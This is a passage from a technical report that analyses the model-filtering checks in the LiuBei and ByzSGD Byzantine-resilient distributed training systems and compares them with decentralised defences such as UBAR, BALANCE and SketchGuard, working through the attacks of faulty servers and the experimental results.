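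The papers also do not explain what happens at the start, when the list is empty. Workers begin at a randomly chosen server, so if one of four servers is Byzantine, about a quarter of the workers begin there. If such a worker accepts its first model without testing it, a k of 40 may become its first limit.

### Why more than three times as many servers

El Mhamdi and colleagues require n_ps > 3f_ps, and their supplement justifies this by counting accepted models. The worst case is a Byzantine server whose models have a very small k, so that they always pass but hardly advance the training. Of every n_ps models, the worker accepts about n_ps − f_ps. If f_ps of those are Byzantine, n_ps − 2f_ps are honest, and honest models are in the majority only if

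n_ps − 2f_ps > f_ps

which is the same as n_ps > 3f_ps. With three servers, one of them Byzantine, the worker would accept one honest model for every Byzantine one. With four servers, it accepts two. Damaskinos and colleagues derived the same worst case for Kardam, where a fraction (n − 2f)/(n − f) of the honest gradients gets through. For four servers this is two thirds, so the worker rejects every third honest model.

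The main text of the LiuBei paper gives a shorter reason, which is that Byzantine servers can put their values in the first 2f_ps positions of the list. It does not explain how f_ps servers would fill 2f_ps positions, and the counting argument is easier to follow.

The guarantee that most accepted models are honest is weak, because in an ordinary step the worker computes its gradient on a single model instead of combining several. In this worst case, every third model is Byzantine. El Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the workers start at different servers, so while one computes a gradient on a Byzantine model, others are computing theirs on honest models.

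False rejections also increase the traffic. The average of 1.25 downloads per step with four servers is correct only if replacements always pass. If every model, including replacements, has a one in four chance of failing, the average rises to 1.33.

### A distant model with a similar gradient

The difference between the local estimate and the old model is just −η_t g_t. The denominator of k is therefore the worker's own step length, and the formula simplifies to

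k = ‖g_{t+1} − g_t‖ / (η_t ‖g_t‖)

The received model affects LiuBei's k only through its gradient, whereas Kardam divides by the distance the model actually moved. If a worker divided by that distance, the random model 5 would get a ratio of 4/4 = 1, the same as an honest model. LiuBei's k equals this ratio multiplied by the number of step lengths between the old model and the received one, which is 40 here. For bowl-shaped losses, leaving the received model out of the denominator therefore makes the check much better at catching distant models.

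This check does not help when the gradient far away is similar to the gradient nearby. Take the loss L = 1 − cos θ, whose gradient is sin θ, and start again at θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is 0.841, the step length is 0.084 and an honest server sends 0.916. The gradient there is 0.793, so k is about 0.58. A Byzantine server can add 2π and send 7.199 instead. This model is 75 step lengths from the honest one, but sin θ repeats every 2π, so the gradient and k are the same for both models and the worker either accepts both or rejects both.

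Dividing by the real distance would not solve this problem, because the ratio for the distant model would fall to about 0.008 and the worker would accept that model even more readily. Any check that only limits how much the gradient changes will miss a model whose gradient has barely changed.

In this example, the distant model is as good as the honest one because the loss repeats along with its gradient. In a neural network, a distant model with a similar gradient could have a much higher loss. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a server can pass the Lipschitz check with a model arbitrarily far from the honest ones, which is why they added the distance check.

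### How noise sets a floor under k

So far the gradients have been exact. In ordinary training, each gradient comes from a fresh mini-batch and has a random error. Let σ be the typical (root-mean-square) length of this error. The errors of two independent mini-batches typically differ by √2σ, so the worker sees the gradient change by about that much even if the model has not moved at all. With fresh mini-batches, k therefore has a floor near

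√2σ / (η‖g‖)

Neither the LiuBei paper nor the ByzSGD paper calculates this floor, so the estimates that follow are original calculations from their formula.

With σ = 1, ‖g‖ = 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the floor is about 71. Training often lowers the learning rate partway through, and a cut to 0.001 raises the floor to about 707. The worker's list is still full of values around 71, so the worker rejects every honest model from every server.

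How long this lasts depends on which values the worker stores. If it stores every value, the limit rises only once the new values make up more than a quarter of the list. After 3,000 steps at the old learning rate, that takes about 1,000 rejections in a row, each wasting a download and a gradient computation. If it stores only accepted values, the limit never recovers.

A gradual decrease in the learning rate also causes problems, and the convergence proofs of both systems assume that the rate falls toward zero. Suppose the learning rate at step t is η₁/t while σ and ‖g‖ stay the same. The floor then grows in proportion to t, and the 75% quantile of all earlier values is about three quarters of the latest one. Each new honest value exceeds the limit by about a third, so the worker keeps rejecting honest models. LiuBei's proof relies on the claim that an honest model's k always lies between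 two other honest values, which is false whenever k keeps rising.

Mini-batch noise also hides the change in the gradient that the check is supposed to measure. In an honest step with little disagreement between workers, the true change adds at most about l to k, and l is about 0.001/η₁ in the experiments' settings. When σ is half of ‖g‖, noise adds about 0.7/η, which is roughly 700 times as much at the initial learning rate.

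Half of ‖g‖ may even be too low an estimate. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured gradient noise during the first 100 training steps to check whether it met MDA's requirements. With 18 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, MDA tolerates noise up to about 1.3 times the length of the true gradient. The measured noise exceeded this limit even with mini-batches of 256 examples, the largest they tried.

At that noise level, the check can give a broken model a lower, apparently safer k than an honest one. If a fault leaves a network with a gradient of zero, the network can no longer learn. Its gradient has changed by exactly ‖g_t‖, so k is 1/η. For an honest model, k exceeds 1/η once the noise is larger than the true gradient, and is about 1.1/η when the noise is 1.3 times the true gradient.

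### Lowering or following the floor

The noise falls only with the square root of the mini-batch size, so lowering the floor from 71 to 7 would take a hundred times as many examples per gradient.

Computing both gradients in the numerator on the same mini-batch works better, because most of the error cancels, leaving mainly the effect of moving the model. The floor largely disappears, and cutting the learning rate no longer causes k to jump. Any other randomness, such as randomly switching off parts of the network, must also be the same both times.

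The worker still needs a fresh mini-batch for the gradient it sends to the servers, so reusing all the old examples would double its computation. It can avoid most of the extra computation by reusing only some of them. For example, it could keep a separate gradient for one eighth of the old mini-batch and recompute only that gradient at the received model, which would add about 12.5% to its computation.

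A sliding window addresses the outdated limit, but not the noise. Damaskinos and colleagues describe the core of Kardam as filtering on quantiles from the recent past, whereas LiuBei's list goes back to the start of training. If the worker keeps only its last 100 values, including those from rejected models, the limit adjusts to a tenfold cut in the learning rate after about 26 rejections instead of 1,000. A shorter window adapts faster, but its quantile is less stable.

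The worker can avoid even those 26 rejections because it knows the learning rate. If it stores ηk instead of k, it compares relative changes in the gradient, ‖g_{t+1} − g_t‖/‖g_t‖. In the example above, the floor of this quantity is 0.71 both before and after the cut. The worker should not rescale this way if it also reuses the mini-batch, because without noise an honest ηk shrinks along with the learning rate. After a tenfold cut, the old limit would be ten times too high.

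The LiuBei and ByzSGD papers don't describe testing any of these fixes. A window or rescaling would reduce false rejections when the learning rate falls, but k would still mostly measure noise. Of these fixes, only reusing the mini-batch makes k reflect how sharply the gradient changes without needing far more data per step.

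## Checking how far the received model lies from the worker's own estimate

The distance check is meant to catch models that pass the Lipschitz check despite being far from the honest ones. The worker rejects the received model if its distance from the worker's local estimate exceeds a certain radius. This takes one subtraction per parameter and doesn't require the gradient at the received model, so it needs much less computation than the Lipschitz check.

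El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced the check in LiuBei as the "models filter" and renamed it the "outliers filter" in ByzSGD, keeping the formula. Both papers set the radius by working out how far an honest server's model can lie from the local estimate.

### Deriving the radius

At step t, a worker has the model θ_t and an honest server has the model θ_t^s. The two models can differ because the worker may have fetched its model from another server. The worker's local estimate is θ_local = θ_t − η_t g_t, and the server's next model is θ_{t+1}^s = θ_t^s − η_t m_t, where m_t is the MDA result.

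By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two is at most the sum of two parts:

‖θ_local − θ_{t+1}^s‖ ≤ ‖θ_t − θ_t^s‖ + η_t‖m_t − g_t‖

The first part is the distance between the models that the worker and the server started from. The second comes from the difference between one worker's gradient and the combined gradient. For this second part, both papers use the inequality

‖m_t − g_t‖ ≤ (n_w − f_w)/(2f_w) · ‖g_t‖

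With 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, the factor is 0.75, so the gradients contribute at most three quarters of a step length.

For the first part, the papers state that two honest models are at most 3T(n_w − f_w)/(4f_w) step lengths apart just after a gather step. They then allow two more step lengths for every step since. Adding everything up, the worker accepts a received model θ if

‖θ_local − θ‖ < η_τ‖g_τ‖ · [(3T + 2)(n_w − f_w)/(4f_w) + 2((t − 1) mod T)]

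where τ is the last gather step. The radius is therefore the step length at the last gather step, multiplied by the number in square brackets.

In the small system, with T = 3, 20 workers and f_w = 8, the number in brackets is about 4.1 just after a gather step. A worker at θ = 1 estimates 0.9 and accepts any model between 0.49 and 1.31. It correctly rejects 5 but accepts the old model, 1, and the step in the wrong direction, 1.1. The Lipschitz check also accepts both.

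The distance check does better than the Lipschitz check on the loss 1 − cos θ. The model shifted by 2π passes the Lipschitz check, but the distance check rejects it because it is 75 step lengths from the worker's own estimate, and the radius never exceeds about 8 step lengths with the same T.

### Errors and gaps in the derivation

Both papers mistakenly print T·(t mod T) where the formula above has τ, the last gather step. With T = 333, the last gather step before step 335 is step 333, but the printed expression gives 333·2 = 666. The correct expression is T⌊t/T⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The code behind the experiments must have used some other reference step than the printed one, because a worker cannot use a gradient from a step that has not happened yet.

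The papers also give the last term in two forms, 2((t − 1) mod T) and 2((t mod T) − 1). These differ only at gather steps, when workers combine models without checking them, so the discrepancy does not affect the check.

Using the step length from the last gather step makes sense for the learning rate, which only falls, so its value at τ is the highest of the interval. The gradient is less predictable. A single mini-batch at step τ sets the scale of the radius for the next 332 steps, so if its gradient is half as long as usual, the radius is half as large for the whole interval.

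The inequality for ‖m_t − g_t‖ is a more serious problem. Both papers attribute it to the guarantees of MDA, but MDA guarantees only that its output is close to some honest gradient, which may not be this worker's. Suppose there are three workers, one of them Byzantine, so the factor (n_w − f_w)/(2f_w) is 1. The honest gradients are 0.1 and 1, and the Byzantine worker also sends 1. MDA averages the two equal gradients and returns 1, which is 0.9 away from the first worker's gradient and nine times as far as the inequality allows.

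The inequality depends on the variance condition, which assumes that the noise in honest gradients is less than (n_w − f_w)/(2f_w) times the length of the true gradient. Even under this condition, the inequality holds only approximately, because the condition limits the typical noise while the inequality is supposed to hold for every gradient.

Neither paper derives the distance between honest models after a gather step. Two honest servers move apart in one step by at most three times the largest distance between honest gradients, according to the argument that gave the limit on T. If that largest distance is (n_w − f_w)/(2f_w) gradient lengths, the servers move apart by at most 3T(n_w − f_w)/(2f_w) step lengths over T steps. The papers use half of this. The gather step may account for the difference, but the papers give no argument for it.

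By the same reasoning, the models could drift apart by 2.25 step lengths per step with f_w = 8 and by 28.5 with f_w = 1, but the formula allows only 2 in both cases. The radius is therefore not proven to contain every honest model, and the check may reject some of them.

The derivation assumes that the worker's current model is honest. If the worker accepted a Byzantine model in the previous step, it computes its local estimate from that model, and the next honest model may lie outside the radius.

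### How large the radius is

Neither paper works out what the formula allows, so the figures here are original calculations based on the experiments' values of T = 333 and 20 workers. The last column, explained below, shows how much the gradient at an accepted model can differ from the gradient at the local estimate.

| Declared Byzantine workers f_w | Radius just after a gather step, in step lengths | Radius at the end of the interval, in step lengths | Permitted gradient error, in gradient lengths |
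|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no bound | no bound | no bound |
| 1 | 4,755 | 5,419 | 4.76 to 5.42 |
| 5 | 751 | 1,415 | 0.75 to 1.42 |
| 8 | 375 | 1,039 | 0.38 to 1.04 |
| 9 | 306 | 970 | 0.31 to 0.97 |

Even with f_w = 8, the check allows the received model to lie 375 step lengths from the worker's own estimate. Training covers at most about 333 step lengths between two gather steps if the steps stay equally long, so the check tolerates an error larger than all the progress honest servers make in that interval. Nearly all of the allowance is for disagreement between honest servers, and only 0.75 step lengths are for the difference between the worker's gradient and the combined one.

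The radius grows as the number of declared Byzantine workers falls, which seems backwards. MDA can tolerate noisier gradients when there are fewer attackers, and the formula uses this tolerable noise level in place of the actual one. With f_w = 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound, even though honest servers always have identical models in this case.

An operator who trusts the workers and distrusts only the servers should therefore still declare a nonzero number of Byzantine workers. With 20 workers, the operator can declare up to nine, and declaring nine reduces the initial radius to 306 step lengths. But MDA then averages only 11 of the 20 gradients, so the combined gradient is noisier.

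More frequent gather steps also shrink the radius. With T = 33 and f_w = 8, it ranges from 38 to 102 step lengths, but the servers have to exchange models ten times as often.

### What the radius means for the gradient

An accepted model does its damage through the gradient that the worker computes on it and sends to the servers. Since the gradient changes by at most l times the distance moved, a model R step lengths from the local estimate can make the gradient wrong by up to

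l η R ‖g‖

If the servers use the highest permitted T, lη is about 1/(3T) at the initial learning rate, or 1/999 for T = 333. A radius of 375 step lengths then permits an error of 0.38 gradient lengths, and a radius of 1,039 permits an error of 1.04. These figures assume the gradient is still about as long as it was at the last gather step.

An error of 0.38 times the gradient's length can turn the gradient by at most 22 degrees, so a step against it still lowers the loss near the local estimate. An error as long as the gradient can cancel it, and a larger one can reverse it. With f_w = 8, the distance check permits errors this large from about 312 steps after a gather step, so it cannot rule out a reversed gradient during the last 20 or so steps of each interval. With f_w = 1, the check cannot rule one out at any step.

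The interval largely cancels out of this calculation. For the highest permitted T, the error is close to

(n_w − f_w)/(4f_w)

just after a gather step and grows by about two thirds of a gradient length by the end of the interval. It starts below one gradient length only if the operator declares more than a fifth of the workers Byzantine, which means at least 5 of 20. A network with a smaller l can use a longer interval, but the wider radius then uses up the advantage.

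The permitted error shrinks if the servers choose a T below the maximum. With T = 33 and all else unchanged, it ranges from 0.04 to 0.10 gradient lengths. It also shrinks in proportion to the learning rate as training goes on. But if the true l is ten times the value used to set T, all the errors in the table are ten times as large. These errors are worst cases, since l describes the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, and the gradient changes less when the model moves in most other directions.

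### Accepting the nearest models of other machines

Distance tests are more common in decentralised learning, which has no server. Each machine trains its own model, sends it to its neighbours in a network and averages it with theirs. Every machine therefore has to check the models it receives, as LiuBei's workers do.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, under plain averaging with no defence, a single malicious machine can shift the model of any other machine by any amount, even through honest machines in between. If every machine averages its own model with those of four neighbours, a change shrinks fivefold at each link, so to shift a model two links away by some vector, the attacker adds 25 times that vector to the model it sends.

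But machines in such a network have a better reference than LiuBei's workers do, because they keep their own models and mix in those of others. A LiuBei worker replaces its model with the received one at every step, so its local estimate is only as good as the last model it accepted.

Jin, He and Dai (2019), in *Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data*, use each machine's own model as the ground truth. Each of N machines fetches the models of all the others and keeps the N − p − 1 closest to its own, where p is the assumed maximum number of Byzantine machines. It averages these with its own model and takes a gradient step from the average. Because each machine compares the others' models with its own, the rule can work even when most machines are Byzantine, a case in which a median would fail.

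In simulations with 50 machines learning to classify handwritten digits, this rule was almost as accurate as training among the honest machines alone. The Byzantine machines added noise to the requester's model, sent random numbers or sent the negative of their own model. Accuracy fell quickly when there were more than p Byzantine machines. The convergence proof assumes that any Byzantine model the rule accepts equals the machine's own model plus random noise that averages to zero, so it does not cover an attacker that always pushes in the same direction.

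For cases where p is unknown, Jin and colleagues replace the ranking with two conditions. The distance between the models must be at most δ/(t + 1), where δ is a constant, and the received model θ_j must satisfy

⟨∇L(θ_j), θ_i − θ_j⟩ ≥ 0

where θ_i is the machine's own model and the gradient comes from its own mini-batch. This is the direction test that LiuBei and ByzSGD lack. For a convex loss, any model that passes has a loss no higher than the machine's own on that mini-batch.

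The best δ depends on the dataset, the attack and the number of machines, so Jin and colleagues left out the distance test in their main experiments and tested only direction. Accuracy was still only about 2% below that of all-honest training, so the distance test was almost unnecessary against these attacks. However, the simulations used a simple classifier with a convex loss, and the result may not hold for neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex.

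### Adding a test of the loss

Guo and colleagues object to relying on distance because two vectors can be close without performing equally well, and sophisticated attacks exploit this. Their rule, UBAR, uses distance only to make a shortlist:

1. The machine shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own.
2. It tests the shortlisted models on its own training samples and keeps those that perform best.

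The machine then averages the remaining models. According to *Basil* (2021), which describes UBAR as the state of the art at the time, the machine gives its own model a weight of α and this average a weight of 1 − α, adds the two, and subtracts its gradient step. If no neighbour's model passes the second stage, the machine uses a single neighbour's model in place of the average.

The shortlist limits how many models undergo the loss test, which takes much more computation than measuring a distance. In image classification experiments, UBAR withstood simple and sophisticated attacks, while the existing defences failed. Guo and colleagues also report an 8- to 30-fold performance improvement over those defences.

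Later papers disagree about whether UBAR needs to know what fraction of a machine's neighbours are malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says it does, while *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) says it does not. Both say that UBAR has no proof that every honest machine ends up with an accurate model.

The objection to distance applies to LiuBei too, since many bad models can lie within a radius of 375 step lengths. A loss test would add very little computation for LiuBei's workers, because they already compute the loss at the received model when computing its gradient. They would need to compare that loss with their old model's loss on the same mini-batch, which takes one extra loss evaluation but no extra gradient.

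### Clipping instead of rejecting

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) uses a softer method called self-centred clipping. If a received model lies farther than a set radius from the machine's own model, the machine moves it to the nearest point within that radius. For example, if the machine's own model is 0.9 and the radius is 0.4, it treats received models of 3 and 5 both as 1.3. An honest model slightly outside the radius still contributes almost fully. A Byzantine model also contributes in every round, but clipping limits its influence.

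Fang and colleagues instead describe the rule as limiting a received model's length to that of the machine's own model. This version would leave the exact negative of the machine's own model unchanged, because the two are equally long.

Self-centred clipping has a convergence proof for non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, and does not require knowing how many neighbours are Byzantine. However, its clipping radius is hard to choose. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) criticises the original analysis for setting this radius with an "oracle" rule even though the method is very sensitive to its value, and proposes a rule that machines can compute.

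### A radius that shrinks during training

BALANCE, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, goes back to accepting or rejecting whole models. In round t of R, machine i accepts a neighbour's model θ_j if

‖θ_i − θ_j‖ ≤ γ e^{−κt/R} ‖θ_i‖

The constant γ sets the initial radius, and κ determines how fast it shrinks. If both are 1, the radius starts equal to the length of the machine's own model and ends at 37% of that length. The machine averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own.

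BALANCE's radius depends on the length of the model, whereas LiuBei's depends on the length of a training step. BALANCE can therefore accept quite different models from neighbours whose data differ, and its exponential factor requires closer agreement as training continues. But γ and κ have to suit the task. LiuBei's formula has no constants to tune, but it needs a value for l and is loose even when that value is right.

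Fang and colleagues prove that BALANCE brings every honest machine close to the minimum if the loss is strongly convex, and close to a point with zero gradient if it is not. It converges at the same rate as training without attackers. Nobody needs to know how many neighbours are malicious, and the network doesn't have to link every pair of machines. In tests with five datasets, nine attacks and twelve network layouts, BALANCE outperformed the existing methods for decentralised learning.

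### Measuring distance before downloading the model

A worker must receive the full model before any of these tests can reject it. Rangwala and colleagues calculate that a machine with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters receives 72 gigabytes per round before it makes its first decision. With their method, SketchGuard, the machine first compares short summaries of the models, called sketches, and downloads a model only if its sketch is close enough to the machine's own.

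To make a sketch, a machine assigns every parameter at random to one of a small number of buckets, multiplies it by a random sign and adds up each bucket. The distance between two sketches approximates the distance between the models, as long as nobody chose the models with the random assignment in mind. An attacker that knows the assignment can easily make a harmful model with the same sketch as an honest one. For example, if a bucket contains the sum of two parameters, the pairs (1, 2) and (101, −98) both give 3.

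SketchGuard adds three rules to prevent this:

- Every machine publishes a cryptographic hash of its model before anyone draws the random assignment, so nobody can fit a model to it.
- The receiver applies the original distance test to every model it downloads, so the sketch never decides which models it trusts.
- The receiver bans any sender whose model does not match its sketch.

Combined with BALANCE's radius, SketchGuard kept the test error within 0.003 of the version without sketches on three image datasets. Under attack, it transferred 70% as many bytes as a full exchange. On emulated links between small devices and data centres, a round took 61% as long as with BALANCE alone. Rangwala and colleagues also tested a model placed just outside the radius, where errors in the sketch might let it through. This attack defeated screening by sketches alone but not the full method.

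A LiuBei worker could screen servers in the same way, which would avoid many full downloads of models that it then rejects. The servers would have to commit to their models before each random draw, which would add a short message to every training step. With sketches, the distance check would need less data but would be no stricter, because the worker would still use the same radius.

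## Running both checks during training, and what experiments found

Each check misses some models that the other catches, so a worker in LiuBei or synchronous ByzSGD runs both on every model it fetches between gather steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this combination in 2019 with one Byzantine server out of four and reported that none of that server's models passed both checks. Some of the further tests in their 2020 ByzSGD paper are hard to reconcile with that result.

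### The worker's loop

Before training starts, all machines use the same random seed to create identical models, which El Mhamdi and colleagues found crucial for reaching high accuracy. Each worker computes a gradient at this model and picks a random server to begin with. In an ordinary training step, it then does the following:

1. It calculates its local estimate from its last model and gradient, while the servers combine the workers' gradients and update their own models.
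2. It fetches the model of one server.
3. It computes the gradient at that model on its own data.
4. It runs the Lipschitz check and the distance check. If the model fails either one, the worker discards it, fetches the next server's model and tests that one instead.
5. Once a model passes both checks, the worker keeps it and sends the new gradient to all servers.

Every T steps, the worker instead fetches the models from all servers, combines them without checking any of them, and computes its gradient at the combined model. The pseudocode leaves out this gradient computation, but LiuBei's written description includes it.

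Suppose the small system has T = 3 and has just had a gather step. The worker's model is 1, the gradient there is 1, the local estimate is 0.9 and all the worker's past values of k are 1. The worker starts with the Byzantine server, which sends 5. The gradient there is 5, so k is 40 and the model fails the Lipschitz check. It also fails the distance check, because it is 4.1 from the local estimate and the radius is about 0.41. The next server sends 0.9, which gives a k of 1 and a distance of 0. The worker keeps this model and sends the gradient 0.9 to all four servers.

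In the next step, an honest server sends 0.81, which also passes. In the gather step that follows, the worker fetches 0.729 from each of the three honest servers and perhaps 5 again from the fourth, and mean-around-median returns 0.729.

The loop computes the gradient before running either check. The distance check does not need that gradient, so a worker could run that check first and skip the gradient computation whenever a model is too far away, as 5 is here.

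Each worker starts one server further along at every step, even after a rejection. A worker that rejects the Byzantine server's model therefore uses the following server twice in a row, first for the replacement and then for its first attempt in the next step. With 20 workers, the server after the Byzantine one sends about 10 models per step, while the others send about 5 each.

### When a worker rejects every honest model

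The loop continues until some model passes, and it has no provision for a step in which all the honest models fail.

In the small system, a single mistake can cause this. Both checks accept 1.1, a step in the wrong direction. A worker that keeps this model has a gradient of 1.1 and a step length of 0.11. Meanwhile, the other workers' gradients have moved the honest servers to 0.81. The gradient there differs from the worker's last one by 0.29, so k is about 2.6 and the worker rejects the model. It rejects the same model from the other two honest servers and returns to the Byzantine server, which can now send 1.2 and pass both checks again.

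With real mini-batches, an honest model that fails the Lipschitz check may pass on a second try, because the worker computes a slightly different gradient each time. The distance check gives the same result on every try within a step, because neither the local estimate nor an honest server's model changes during the step.

A worker could recognise this situation. At most f_ps servers are Byzantine, so if the worker rejects models from more than f_ps servers in one step, at least one rejection was false. It could then fetch all the models and combine them, as in a gather step. In the example, it would do this after rejecting its second honest server, and mean-around-median would return 0.81. Neither paper includes such a rule.

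### What a rejection reveals about a server

Over 500 steps, a worker begins with each of four servers about 125 times. If it falsely rejects 1% of honest models, each honest server causes about one false alarm. Assuming the rejections are independent, each honest server has a 72% chance of causing at least one. A worker that banned servers after their first rejection would soon ban most of the honest ones.

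A running count of rejections is much more informative. A Byzantine server that fails every time is rejected 125 times, while an honest one has about a 1 in 600 chance of being rejected six or more times. A worker could therefore identify the Byzantine server within a few dozen steps.

The published loop keeps no such count. LiuBei's description calls a server "suspected" when its model fails, but the worker only ignores that one model and contacts the server again four steps later. A Byzantine server can therefore keep wasting downloads until training ends.

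Banning servers can be risky because false rejections are not always independent. After a sharp cut in the learning rate, a worker may reject the models of every honest server. A worker should therefore compare the servers' rejection counts before banning any of them.

Even that comparison can mislead a worker that has accepted a bad model. In the example with 1.1, all three honest servers receive a rejection and the Byzantine server receives none. The fixed order makes this worse because the server just after the Byzantine one is always blamed first. Choosing a server at random in each step would spread the false alarms more evenly.

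### Four attacks by one server

The main tests in both papers trained CifarNet, an image classifier with about 1.8 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The tests used 20 workers and 4 servers, with T set to 333, the maximum the theory allowed for this setup. Without an attack, the classifier reached about 67% accuracy.

One server was Byzantine and attacked in one of four ways:

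- multiplying the correct model by a negative number
- setting a randomly chosen 10% of the weights to zero
- replacing the weights with random numbers
- multiplying every weight by 1.035

In the 2019 tests, training reached the same accuracy under each attack as without one. El Mhamdi and colleagues report that some of the Byzantine server's models passed one of the checks, but none passed both. They do not say how many models this covers, but in 500 steps, 20 workers would fetch about 2,500 models from that server. The 2020 paper describes the same four attacks but omits the claim that no bad model passed both checks, and says only that training reached "a high accuracy".

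The accuracy is weak evidence that the checks helped, because neither paper reports a run with the same attacks and the checks switched off. In each step, about 5 of the 20 workers begin with the Byzantine server, and without checks they would compute their gradients on bad models. But if the operator has declared 8 Byzantine workers, MDA leaves out 8 of the 20 gradients, which may well include those 5, so the classifier might have learned just as well without any checks.

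The server tests also seem to have had no Byzantine workers. If so, all honest servers received the same gradients and their models stayed identical. Most of the distance check's radius is an allowance for disagreement between honest servers, which these tests would not have exercised. In separate tests, 8 Byzantine workers lowered the accuracy to about 40%.

### Why the 1.035 result is surprising

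Multiplying weights by 1.035 is the subtlest of the four attacks, and it succeeds in the small system. The Byzantine server sends 0.9315 instead of 0.9. This makes k about 0.69 and the distance about 0.03, so the worker accepts the model.

For a neural network, whether the distance check rejects an attack depends on the length of the parameter vector relative to a training step. Multiplying every weight by 1.035 moves the model by 3.5% of its length. Setting a random 10% of the weights to zero moves it by about 32% (the square root of 0.1), and multiplying every weight by −1 moves it by 200%. This report's own calculations below use the papers' formula, with 20 workers and T = 333, to show how long a model must be before the distance check rejects each attack. Each range runs from just after a gather step to the end of the interval.

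| Attack | Shift, as a share of the model's length | Length needed with f_w = 8, in step lengths | Length needed with f_w = 1, in step lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by −1 | 200% | 190 to 520 | 2,400 to 2,700 |
| Setting 10% of weights to zero | 32% | 1,200 to 3,300 | 15,000 to 17,000 |
| Multiplying by 1.035 | 3.5% | 10,700 to 29,700 | 136,000 to 155,000 |

The distance check can reject the 1.035 model in every step only if the parameter vector is at least 29,700 times as long as a training step, even with 8 declared Byzantine workers. This is possible if the learning rate is low, but neither paper reports the lengths of its parameter vectors or training steps.

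The Lipschitz check probably contributed little here. In a simple five-layer network with no constant terms, raising every weight by 3.5% raises the outputs by about 19%. The resulting change in the gradient would be hard to distinguish from the mini-batch noise, which El Mhamdi and colleagues found to be larger than the gradient early in training.

The attack may also have been easier to detect than it sounds. It is unclear from the papers whether the server multiplied its stored model by 1.035 in every step or only the copy it sent out. If it multiplied the stored model, the error would have compounded and doubled the weights after about 20 steps, which a worker could easily have detected.

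The attack takes its name from *A little is enough*, an attack on gradients that hides small changes within the normal variation between honest workers. The server version used a fixed factor not tuned to either check. None of the four attacks came from an adaptive server.

### How often workers rejected honest models

El Mhamdi and colleagues counted false rejections after 500 steps without an attack. The rate never exceeded 1% and hardly changed with T. It was zero for T = 1 only because every step is then a gather step and the checks never run.

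El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeated the count with a Byzantine server:

| Behaviour of the Byzantine server | Highest rate of false rejections |
|---|---|
| No attack | 1% |
| Multiplying the model by a negative number | 25% |
| Other attacks | 3.5% |

These percentages are shares of all the models that workers received, including bad ones. If workers reject and replace every bad model, one in five downloads is bad, so a rate of 3.5% means they rejected about 4.4% of the honest models.

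The 1% is much lower than the 25% of honest models that a worker would be expected to reject if k shows no trend. In LiuBei's supplement, El Mhamdi and colleagues themselves put the average at n_ps + f_ps downloads every n_ps steps, or five models every four steps.

A falling k could explain the difference. If k falls steadily, the highest quarter of the list comes from the first quarter of training, so after 500 steps the limit is roughly k's value at step 125. If honest values vary by about 10% around the trend, a drop in k of about a fifth between steps 125 and 500 would be enough to bring false rejections down to 1%.

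Such a fall is plausible early in training but unlikely to last. Gradients usually shrink relative to their noise as a model approaches a minimum, which makes k rise. The 500 steps cover only one and a half intervals at T = 333, so the count does not show what happens late in training or after a cut in the learning rate.

The experiments may also have used a different limit from the printed one, as they must have done for the distance check.

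### The 25% under the reversed attack

El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain the 25% by noting that one in four servers is Byzantine. That share limits how often a worker tries the Byzantine server first, but not how many honest models the worker rejects, which is what the 25% is supposed to measure.

Under the other attacks, the rates stayed at or below 3.5%, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that the checks removed only Byzantine models. Mistakenly counting bad models that workers had correctly rejected probably doesn't explain the difference, because workers supposedly rejected all the bad models under those attacks too.

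Alternatively, workers may really have rejected that many honest models because they had accepted some reversed ones. A worker that accepts a reversed model calculates its next local estimate from it, so the next honest model may look wrong. If each bad model led to one false rejection, a worker would falsely reject one of the five models it downloads every four steps, or 20%, which is not far below the reported 25%.

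This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that the reversed attack was most effective when T was 50 or more. The radius of the distance check grows almost in proportion to T, so a reversed model that fails the check at T = 10 may pass it at T = 333. The Lipschitz check might also miss the attack, because reversing the weights can leave a network with almost no gradient, and when the mini-batch noise is large, such a network can have a lower k than an honest one.

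The accuracy under the reversed attack also suggests that workers accepted some reversed models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that accuracy fluctuated more toward the end of training when T was larger, and was most stable at T = 1. Without an attack, T made almost no difference to the progress per step. If workers had rejected every reversed model, they would have computed all their gradients on honest models, and T should not have mattered under the attack either. This reasoning assumes that the attacker was a server, but the paper describes it only as a "Byzantine machine" in this test.

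If reversed models passed the distance check, the 1.035 models must have passed it too, since they are much closer to the honest ones. Workers would then have had to reject all the 1.035 models with the Lipschitz check, which is poorly suited to detecting such a small change. This reading of the 2020 results is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that no bad model passed both checks in 2019. Separate counts for each check and each attack would resolve this, but neither paper gives them.

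### Accuracy and speed

Without an attack, the final accuracy of LiuBei and ByzSGD was about 5% below that of ordinary TensorFlow training, and the gap was wider with smaller mini-batches. Both papers attribute the loss to robust aggregation. The checks are probably not responsible, because the asynchronous version of ByzSGD lost about as much accuracy without them.

Training also took longer, with an overhead of about 24% for LiuBei, according to El Mhamdi and colleagues. The 2020 paper gives 32% for ByzSGD, based on the time needed to reach 60% accuracy. TensorFlow took 268 seconds, so a 32% overhead means about 354 seconds. This figure is for the slowest version of ByzSGD tested. The synchronous version was always faster than the asynchronous one, so the 32% must be for a version without the checks.

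The checks save time compared with combining models at every step, allowing up to 70% more updates per second. However, that gain and both overheads come from runs without an attack, where workers rarely needed a second download.

A Byzantine server that fails the checks slows down every worker, because in synchronous training the servers wait for all workers, including those that have to fetch and test a second model. With 20 workers and one Byzantine server out of four, the chance that no worker contacts that server first in a given step is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Almost every step therefore takes as long as two downloads and two gradient computations, one after the other.

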